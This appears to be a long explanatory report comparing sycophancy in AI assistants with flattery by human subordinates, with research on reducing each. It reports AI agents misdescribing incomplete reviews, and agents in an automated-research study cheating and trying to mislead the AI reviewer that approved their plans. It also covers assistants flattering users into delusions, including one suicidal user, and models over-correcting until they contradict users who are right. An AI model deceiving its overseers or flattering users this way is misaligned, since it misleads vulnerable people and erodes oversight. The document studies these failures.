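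Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. They also cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These figures count cases that came to somebody's attention, so they can't show how often such delusions occur or how many people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

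In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, according to Fortune (2025). Four of these seven people had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports on a separate suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but didn't.

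*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply to Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had indicated on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life. The reply was an affectionate farewell that praised him. If the transcript is accurate, the reply was appalling, but a court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT caused his death.

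In another case, police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported in December. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling let the case proceed alongside related ones in state courts but did not establish that ChatGPT was to blame.

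A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight filed by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs over two days. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also present its models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still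 learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have found that an assistant's agreement caused a death.

We can't settle this by counting lawsuits either. Worldwide, about 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 100,000 suicides a year among a billion users even if assistants had no effect. If assistants raised the risk by 1%, they would cause about 1,000 more deaths a year, and nobody could tell from the total. A 1% reduction from giving lonely people someone to talk to would be equally hard to detect.

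Other plaintiffs allege medical harm. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's bad advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Even if both accounts are true, the fault may have been ignorance rather than sycophancy, since ChatGPT might have given anyone the same wrong answers.

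Business losses are harder to find. Bernard and Hendrix mention poor tax advice among the harms that the states allege, but nobody appears to have documented a company losing money on a plan that an assistant wrongly endorsed, so there is no known AI counterpart to Nokia's losses.

### How repeated agreement misleads a rational user

Chandra and colleagues tested whether a more sensible person than Torres would have been safe, using a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts out 50% sure of a false claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current confidence. The assistant looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one, and the user updates as if the assistant had picked it impartially.

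Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim and a 60% chance of supporting the truth. If the claim were true, these chances would be reversed, so a piece that supports the claim multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim. This requires odds of 99 to 1, so the user has to hear 12 more pieces for the claim than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

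With an impartial assistant this almost never happens. The chance of ever getting that far ahead is

(0.4 / 0.6)¹² = 0.8%

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals became significantly more common even when the assistant was sycophantic in 10% of its replies. When it was sycophantic in every reply and free to invent evidence, half the users became convinced of the false claim.

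Forcing the assistant to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Suppose that it always picks whichever true fact best supports the user's stated opinion. If the user voices the false claim, the assistant can support it unless both facts point the other way, so it does so

1 − 0.6² = 64%

of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial assistant. If the user voices the true view, the assistant mentions a fact against it only when both facts point that way, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. A user whose confidence in the false claim is q will therefore hear support for it with probability

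0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This passes 50% once q exceeds about 71%. Three supporting facts in a row would raise a new user's confidence from 50% to 77%, and from there the conversation tends to make the mistake worse. Batista and Griffiths showed that selected examples can mislead a rational person. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's growing confidence also affects what the assistant selects next.

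Warning users helped too. The researchers simulated users who know the assistant may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is as they go. These users fell into far fewer spirals, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still fell into significantly more than with an impartial assistant. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious and the users stopped trusting the assistant. For users who knew the risk, an assistant that selected true facts was more misleading than one that made things up, because selection is harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect his chatbot was sycophantic, but he continued to spiral.

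The simulation shows that a user can spiral without being irrational, but its rates are not forecasts. Chandra and colleagues suggest, based on SycEval, that real assistants are sycophantic in 50–70% of replies. That range is probably much too high, because most of the changed answers in SycEval were corrections. The simulated user also has no source of information besides the assistant. Real users can ask a friend or read a newspaper, so they may be safer than this ideal reasoner, at least until they cut themselves off from other people, as Torres did.

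The model is not specific to software, and Chandra and colleagues suggest extending it to yes-men. A chief executive whose subordinates mention only favourable facts could spiral the same way, but probably more slowly. Park and colleagues' respondents recalled overstating their agreement only about three times a year, whereas a user can have a hundred exchanges with an assistant in an evening.

### What scale changes

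The GPT-4o update reached a product with about 500 million weekly users. At that size, even rare harms affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which distinguishes assistants from employees more than scale does, since there are also a great many subordinates and their flattery adds up too.

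Suppose that a manager shows the warehouse plan to five advisers, each of whom has a 60% chance of flattering instead of giving an honest opinion. If they are independent, the chance that all five flatter is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 8%

If the advisers are five copies of one model, they may all respond to the plan the same way, and the chance could be as high as 60%. The middle row of the table assumes that the advisers respond identically half the time and independently the other half.

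| Advisers | All five flatter | At least one is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8% | 92% |
| Partly alike | 34% | 66% |
| Identical | 60% | 40% |

The manager needs only one honest adviser to find out about the supplier, so asking five independent people is very useful. Asking the same assistant five times may only make the manager more confident. In practice, copies of the assistant don't always agree, because replies vary with chance and the wording of the question, so 60% is an upper limit.

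Switching to another company's assistant may help less than users would hope. All 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured whatever the user was leaning towards, though the models may differ in which plans they wrongly praise.

Human advisers aren't independent either. Five subordinates who fear the same boss's reaction may all keep quiet. Vuori and Huy describe fears that Nokia's managers shared, and nobody on the Challenger call answered when Reinartz asked for objections. A manager who consults five frightened subordinates could be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. But subordinates at different companies have different bosses, and silence at one company doesn't normally spread to the others.

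Suppose 1,000 managers at different companies each ask one adviser about a similar plan. On average, 600 get flattery whether the advisers are independent people or identical copies. With independent people, the number will almost always be between about 550 and 650. With identical copies, there is a 60% chance that all 1,000 managers get flattery and a 40% chance that none do. Shared errors therefore make the worst outcome much worse, which matters most when the companies' decisions affect each other, for example if all 1,000 rely on the same late supplier.

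People are more likely to notice a shared fault, and the developer can fix it for everyone at once. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days. NASA, by contrast, had classed the O-rings as critical for three years before the accident, and no single fix can make every middle manager more candid. But GPT-4o's flattery was unusually blatant. A milder fault could last for years if every assistant is slightly too agreeable, because users would have nothing more honest to compare them with.

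Most conversations with assistants also have low stakes. Someone who gets too much praise for a poem loses very little, whereas a yes-man who advises the head of a company or state can affect decisions on which millions of people depend. Suppose that flattery leads a head of state to adopt a policy that costs 50 million people $200 each, or $10 billion in total. An assistant would have to cost each of a billion users $10 to do as much damage. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why we can't judge which kind of flattery is worse by the number of users alone.

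The harm also falls on different people. Challenger's crew did not decide to launch in the cold, while most of the alleged victims of sycophantic assistants were the users. Suzanne Adams is an exception, and there would be many more such victims if powerful people relied on assistants for important decisions. If a head of state asked an assistant to check a yes-man's advice, the assistant could easily repeat the same opinion.

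## How far can sycophancy be removed from an assistant?

Users and developers can both make an assistant less sycophantic, sometimes just by rephrasing a sentence, but nobody has removed sycophancy completely. Several of the stronger methods, which train or tell an assistant not to give in to mistaken users, may also make it ignore users who are right.

### Asking instead of telling

The manager can write "March is a realistic opening date" or ask "Is March a realistic opening date?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much this choice affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty and wording. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them. Two AI graders then gave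 each answer up to three points for each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of a possible 15. Introducing a claim with "I believe" produced much more sycophancy than stating it plainly, and "I am convinced" added only a little more. The models therefore seem to have reacted mainly to somebody holding the opinion, and less to how strongly they held it.

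Some of the 24 points may come from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the answer to agree with. In a more useful second experiment, the researchers had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it, and compared this with telling the model not to be sycophantic. The last column converts their results from log-odds, which are hard to picture, starting from a sycophancy score that half of the answers exceed without any intervention.

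| Remedy | Change in log-odds of a higher score | Answers above that score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | −0.62 | 35% |
| Have the model rewrite the statement as a question, then answer | −0.97 | 27% |
| Have a separate model rewrite it and pass on the question | −1.68 | 16% |

The separate rewriter probably works best because the model that answers never sees the user's opinion. But it requires running a second model and could remove useful information. If the manager writes that March is realistic because the supplier has hired more drivers, the rewriter needs to remove the opinion about March but keep the information about the drivers. The experiment didn't test this because its statements were claims without supporting reasons.

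The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a shorter account for the public, advises developers to put the rewriting instruction in the system prompt and users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs. It cautions that the tests covered only single exchanges on subjects without a correct answer. The advice is probably harder to follow in a long conversation, where the manager may have revealed a preference for March several messages earlier.

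### Telling the assistant not to flatter

Direct instructions helped in that experiment, but they can also backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six models contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that pushed towards "yes" or "no". Their measure of sycophancy is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when pushed towards yes / share when pushed towards no)

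(They add a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 0 means the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered "yes" ten times as often when the user favoured that answer.

Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This lowered the sycophancy scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to zero, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when the models were generally most sycophantic without it.

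A more elaborate prompt worked much better than the simple instruction. It contained ten worked examples in which a model noted what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answered from general knowledge, and only then decided. When users sounded certain, this prompt lowered Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. The model had been about 25 times as likely to answer "yes" when pushed that way, and afterwards the push made almost no difference. The comparison is a little unfair because the models that received only the simple instruction had to answer in one word, so some of the improvement may come from having room to reason.

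The same prompt overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users on these questions. The worked examples moved its average score from −0.06 to about −0.23. When users sounded certain, the score was −0.37, so Haiku answered "yes" less than half as often when the user insisted on "yes" as when the user insisted on "no". Its answers still depended on the user's opinion, so a manager could not treat them as independent advice.

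Instructions also do not guarantee honest reports from agents. Most agents misdescribed their incomplete reviews, even when the prompt asked how they had scoped the work.

### Changing the rewards

A prompt leaves the trained habit in place and has to be included every time. A developer can instead change the rewards that encourage agreement. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman tried this at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research centre in Berkeley. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside the reward model, and lowered the reward when the probe detected it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) presents this as a general way to reduce behaviour that training on human ratings doesn't discourage enough.

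The difficulty is deciding how much to deduct. Suppose that a reward model gives an answer 0.3 for being right and 0.4 for agreeing with the user, and that the assistant agreed half the time before this training. When the user is wrong, an agreeing answer beats a correction by 0.1. When the user is right, agreeing wins by 0.7. If the penalty for departing from the original model is 0.1, the formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived gives these results for different deductions:

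| Deduction for agreeing | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 27% |

A deduction of 0.4 exactly cancels the bias. With a deduction of 0.8, the assistant almost never endorses a mistake, but it also contradicts most users who are right. A developer who tested the assistant only on mistaken users would think 0.8 was the best setting.

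These numbers are invented, but researchers have encountered the same problem. The forum post *yes boss the ai that always agrees with you is not helping* describes a 2026 study by Fein and colleagues, who found that most of the models they examined agreed with a user's wrong suggestion more than 24% of the time. When they tried to penalize a model for this, it started disagreeing with everything.

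A developer could penalize only undeserved agreement, but that requires knowing when the user is wrong. Raters become less reliable at judging this as misconceptions get harder to detect. It is easiest for questions with known answers, where people least need an adviser's judgment.

### Training on better answers

Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to respond the same way with and without pressure from the user. The developer asks a question neutrally and keeps the model's answer, then adds a user's mistaken opinion to the question and trains the model to give the same answer. Because the training examples come from the model itself, the developer doesn't need human ratings or a better model to copy.

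Training an assistant to stick to the answer it gives when asked neutrally can make it only as good as it already was when asked that way. If it wrongly answers that a supplier is punctual, the training will make the error harder to correct. The training also has to distinguish unsupported opinions from useful information, or the assistant will learn to ignore both.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for training methods of this kind. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, hallucination and sycophancy. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could share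 results, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, and 98% of their methods trained it on its own non-sycophantic answers. They had to improve its scores on three tests, which covered factual answers, feedback on users' work and the Reddit conflicts. For each test, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

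and then combined the results in a way that gave no credit to a method that left any of the tests unimproved. This matters because a cure for factual agreement might do nothing about flattery.

The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, but they did not eliminate sycophancy. When the researchers reran the sycophancy project to see which parts of their set-up mattered, the two complete versions closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Closing a quarter of that gap would raise a model's score from 60% to 70%. These were single runs, and the model was tiny compared with the ones behind commercial assistants, so a developer with more time and computing power might do considerably better.

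The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven of the faults the humans tackled. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning AI method was the best of about 150. The agents were far cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

The trained models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten projects. None of these declines was large enough to fail the study's check, but a drop of about 11 points could still pass. The researchers otherwise tested only mathematics and general knowledge, so they could have missed a model that had become reluctant to accept valid corrections.

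The study found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. The rules forbade training on material that closely resembled a sycophancy test, but one agent sought to do so, reasoning that if it varied the wording enough, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the study's reported methods came from cheating. Still, the people supervising this project to make one model more honest had to guard against something very like agentic upward deception by another model.

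Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, although the combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reduced sycophancy.

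### Changing the model's internals

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In steering, they find a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and add or subtract it while the model writes. In pruning, they set selected weights to zero. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad chose the 1,000 weights that they disabled by estimating, for each weight w,

−w × (rate at which the error on sycophantic answers changes with w)

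A high value means removing the weight should make those answers less likely. The researchers did not remove weights that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions.

Pruning reduced factual sycophancy on questions, wording and kinds of pressure that the researchers hadn't used to choose which weights to prune. Steering worked less reliably in new situations. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so the manager couldn't apply them to ChatGPT.

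The pruned models had become harder to correct, but only the separate test with reliable sources showed this. They did about as well as before on tests of reading, factual knowledge and programming, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

### How to recognize over-correction

Shapira and colleagues found the same side effect with simpler methods. They gave models system prompts warning against deferring to the user, and tried steering on two open models. Both methods made the models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow experts, textbooks and tool results, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

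To detect this, a test has to include users and sources who are right, as half of Shapira and colleagues' questions did. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus would look much better on a test that measured only resistance to the user. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, Opus's rate rose by only 6 percentage points, to 27%, while Sonnet's rose by 20, to 98%. Sonnet adopts suggestions much too readily, but it was better than Opus at distinguishing good reasons to change its answer from poor ones.

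Researchers could instead count how often a change makes the answer right, as Huang and Zhang did with arithmetic problems. That is probably the better measure when the model can check the answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that when it can't, researchers should judge a change by the evidence available at the time, because even reliable sources contain errors and careless guesses are sometimes right. An assistant that trusts the supplier's own delivery records has behaved sensibly even if someone later finds a mistake in them.

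Coirault (2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reported in October that a team of researchers had managed to curb chatbots' habit of approving of whatever users say. It would be useful to know whether the chatbots still approved when users deserved it.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their worked examples did not make models less responsive to real evidence. This is plausible because considering what the answer would have been if the user had held the opposite view removes the effect of the user's opinion but not of any facts the user gave. Haiku's contrariness shows that the method still needs checking on each model.

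### Are newer assistants less sycophantic?

Developers' own figures suggest progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. In a 2026 Anthropic study quoted by Willison, an automatic classifier assessed conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly, and it found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because it comes from ordinary conversations rather than prompts designed to provoke sycophancy.

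Outside researchers have found a similar improvement, at least since GPT-4o. In Dubois and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's odds of getting a higher sycophancy score were nearly five times GPT-5's and about three times Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also the graders, and they may have favoured answers like their own. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models and found that sycophancy was not increasing over time. It is reasonable to think the worst flattery of early 2025 has become less common, but not that every new model improves on the last. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 belong to the same generation and gave very different results.

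A low average can also hide high rates of sycophancy on particular subjects. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If a company set a limit of 10% across all conversations, a model with these rates could still pass if it was rarely sycophantic on other subjects. A separate limit for each subject would catch this.

Such a test could have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released without one. But a test becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents optimized for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A company that relies on a release test should therefore keep it from the people or agents who train the model. The test should also include users who are right, since otherwise a model that contradicts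 everybody would get a perfect score.

Blocking a release because of sycophancy delays the new model's other improvements. The company also has to decide how much sycophancy is acceptable, and no experiment can settle that. Someone sharing a first poem may reasonably want more encouragement than someone about to sign a warehouse lease.

### What users will accept

When a developer makes its assistant less sycophantic, some customers may want the old one back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had come to see the model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and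 said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because those who didn't pay couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. But the figure suggests that most customers were content with a replacement that flattered them less, or at least didn't mind enough to switch back.

Some of the protesters missed the model's warmth or writing style, and others had built their work around the model, so they weren't necessarily asking for flattery. But these qualities may be hard to separate from sycophancy. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI's tests suggest that a little warmth need not have this effect, although the company was testing its own product.

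Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant. They also weren't more inclined to seek AI advice on the kinds of decision where that advice pushed people further towards their first opinion. This is good evidence that the average person doesn't want ever more flattery. But the participants had talked to an assistant for a few minutes about decisions set by researchers, whereas some of GPT-4o's defenders had confided in it for months.

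A small group can still influence a company if its members care much more than everyone else. Suppose 3% of subscribers would cancel if an assistant became more candid, while the other 97% would slightly prefer the change but pay the same either way. The company would lose 3% of its subscription revenue by making a change that almost all its customers liked. It might recover the money if candour attracted new customers, but people can't easily tell from a short trial which assistant would have warned them about the supplier.

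## How far can organizations get people to speak up, and is that harder?

Organizations can get people to speak up more, but a short course or a few emails usually changes little. The largest increases in a randomized experiment came from a survey that made it impossible to know who had really complained. Researchers mostly measure attitudes or reports, so they know much less about whether speaking up leads to better decisions. On most points, getting staff to be candid looks harder than correcting an AI assistant, but a manager can do more about subordinates' silence than about a model that another company trained.

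### Asking managers to invite concerns

The best field experiment on managers took place in autumn 2021 at Sandoz, then the generic drugs division of Novartis. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) tried to increase psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can speak up without embarrassment or punishment. They randomly divided the company's teams into three groups. In two of them, managers received emails from the company's leadership encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, with a one-page guide on what to ask. Managers in one group were to ask about each person's needs and aspirations, and those in the other were to ask what was getting in the way of people's work. Managers in the third group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

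Fernández Castro (2025), in *Managing Culture*, reports results for 544 teams with 4,349 employees. After six weeks, the guide about personal needs had raised psychological safety by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, from a base of about 83. This is 14% of a standard deviation, enough to move a team from the middle of the ranking to above about 56% of the others. The guide about obstacles had half the effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

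In the 2022 analysis, the guide about needs raised scores by 4.4 points among the third of teams that had started lowest, but not among the third that had started highest, which already scored above 90. The guide was sent in a few emails that managers were free to ignore, yet those who received it also held 23% more one-to-one meetings.

However, the score averaged employees' agreement with two statements, that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and that their team valued different perspectives, so it doesn't measure candour. A separate survey about the whole company included the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences", and agreement with that did not change. The warehouse subordinate would need to believe something much closer to that statement. The final surveys came soon after the emails stopped, so nobody knows how long the improvement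 lasted. The researchers also didn't record whether employees reported more problems or managers made better decisions.

A manager's openness seems to matter most to employees who feel they have little power. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarizes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, all by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. People who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns, but this effect was significantly weaker when they considered their supervisor open to input. So a manager may be able to reduce silence without giving up authority. In the surveys, however, the causation could run the other way, because employees who have spoken up without trouble may conclude that their supervisor is open.

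### Teaching people to speak up

An organization can train subordinates to speak up instead of trying to change the boss. Around 1980, airlines began teaching junior pilots to challenge captains, and hospitals later borrowed the idea.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston. Each doctor went through a simulated case with one occasion to challenge a surgeon, one to challenge a nurse and one to challenge a fellow anaesthesiologist. A randomly chosen half attended the workshop before the simulation, and the rest attended afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference on any of the three occasions. The doctors often said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions.

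More practice didn't clearly help either. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed student respiratory therapists at two Canadian colleges. All learned phrases for raising an alarm, built on the words "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". A randomly chosen half also practised with an on-screen simulation. Two weeks later, each student met an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. To pass, the student had to object three times. About six months after the practice, the researchers tested the students again with a different scene.

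| Test | Passed, with on-screen practice | Passed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | 18 of 23 (78%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Six months later | 9 of 16 (56%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

A sample this small could miss a moderate benefit, but only three of the 34 students in the second test used any of the phrases they had been taught. The pass rate in that test may have been lower because the students had to notice a physician breaking the rules of sterility, at one point by taking a tube out of a rubbish bin and reusing it. Several watched this happen and later insisted that they hadn't seen it. A count of silent employees would have included them, although they had nothing to withhold.

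In the first test, 95% of students at one college passed, compared with 60% at the other. Staff at the college with the higher pass rate pointed to an instructor who had encouraged students to challenge authority since the start of their course. The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, and the colleges may differ in other ways. Still, years with a respected teacher who welcomes objections could plausibly do more to get students to speak up than an afternoon of training.

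Other evidence is more encouraging. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training significantly improved nurses' behaviour, but not their attitudes or confidence. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found mixed results across 14 healthcare programmes. In one programme, interns were more positive about speaking up to seniors after the training but did not behave significantly differently in a practical exercise, which is the opposite of the pattern among nurses. A company therefore can't assume that a survey of how safe its staff feel will show what they will say.

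Few of these studies come close to measuring whether decisions improved. In one programme that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, near misses and serious incidents requiring investigation fell markedly after the training, though something else might have reduced them. In another, reports of unprofessional behaviour rose over three years. Both changes look like successes, but from the number of reports alone, a hospital couldn't easily tell whether the number of problems had changed or staff's willingness to report them had.

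Speaking up leads to better decisions only if someone acts on it. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study of 555 times employees raised ideas or problems in a formal tracking system. The organization acted on 71% of them on average and on 83% of the urgent ones. These rates are encouraging, but employees chose to enter these items in a system designed to handle them. A remark to a busy manager about late shelving is probably less likely to be acted on.

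### When the boss still controls careers

Reviewers of this research often blame hierarchy for the weak results. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023) write in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* that programmes disappoint because professional and organizational culture doesn't support speaking up. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, a review of 34 studies, attributes success and failure to hierarchical relationships and psychological safety. A course can teach the subordinate how to raise the late deliveries, but her manager still decides her pay.

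Inviting concerns has a similar weakness, because one bad reaction can undo it. In the earlier example, the subordinate expected a benefit of 5 from warning the manager and a loss of 40 if the manager resented it. She therefore speaks only while she thinks the chance of resentment is below 12.5%. Suppose that she has seen the manager receive bad news ten times and react badly once, so she puts the chance at 10%. If the manager now snaps at her, her estimate becomes

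2 / 11 = 18%

and she goes quiet. She would have to see six calm reactions in a row to bring the estimate back below 12.5%:

2 / 17 = 11.8%

But she has stopped bringing bad news, so she can only see those reactions if braver colleagues still bring it. If they all make the same calculation she did, the manager may never get to show that the outburst was unusual. The numbers are invented, and real people don't keep such careful records, but the example illustrates why an organization can lose candour quickly and regain it slowly.

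Career concerns can also work in the organization's favour. Fernández Castro describes another experiment, run with Hoa Ho and Maren Mickeler, at 78 branches of a large bank in Uganda. In randomly chosen branches, the bank gave public awards to the employees whom colleagues and supervisors rated most helpful. Two months later, staff in those branches were 21% more likely than staff in the other branches to contribute their expertise when asked, and after six months they were 25% more likely. Most trials on speaking up followed people for less than six months.

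The researchers also varied who would find out about the first contribution. When it was private, 43% of staff contributed in branches without awards and 44% in branches with them. When top management would know, the awards raised contributions by 30%. The awards therefore seem to have worked because staff thought helping would benefit their reputations and careers, not because they had become more generous. A company might try similar awards for reporting problems early. However, sharing expertise rarely annoys anyone, and the subordinate could win an award for her helpful advice about floor space while still not mentioning the supplier.

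Leaders also have a selfish reason to change what they reward. Rogers and colleagues found that when a leader grants favours to flatterers, observers consider the leader less competent and the organization less fair, and feel less committed to the leader. The effect on how warm the leader seems is mixed, and a leader whom observers don't know well may even gain from appearing generous. A manager who wants a reputation for good judgment therefore has reason to avoid promoting admirers too visibly. But this does little to protect subordinates who disagree, because a manager can stop rewarding flattery and still punish bad news. Observers are also less likely to notice a reward for quiet agreement than one for a fawning compliment.

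### Anonymous channels

If the boss's power is the obstacle, the organization can try to hide who is speaking. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They telephoned 2,245 workers at two factories of a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them.

The method that worked is called hard garbling. The survey software automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker says. If a list of complaints leaks, any worker on it can plausibly blame the software. The company can still work out how common complaints are. If the software turns a share *g* of all answers into complaints, then

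real share of complaints = (recorded share − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose *g* is 20% and the survey records complaints from 26% of workers. The share who actually complained is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.8 = 7.5%, and a worker with a recorded complaint has only a 29% chance (7.5 / 26) of having made one.

| What the supervisor did | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
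| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

These effects are much larger than those of the emails and workshops. Two gentler methods, chatting to build rapport and not recording the worker's team or supervisor, had no significant effect on their own. The workers apparently needed a way to deny having complained, and a promise of discretion wasn't enough. Boudreau and colleagues had no independent record of what the supervisors did, so they couldn't confirm the extra reports were true. But workers had little obvious reason to invent complaints only when the software protected them.

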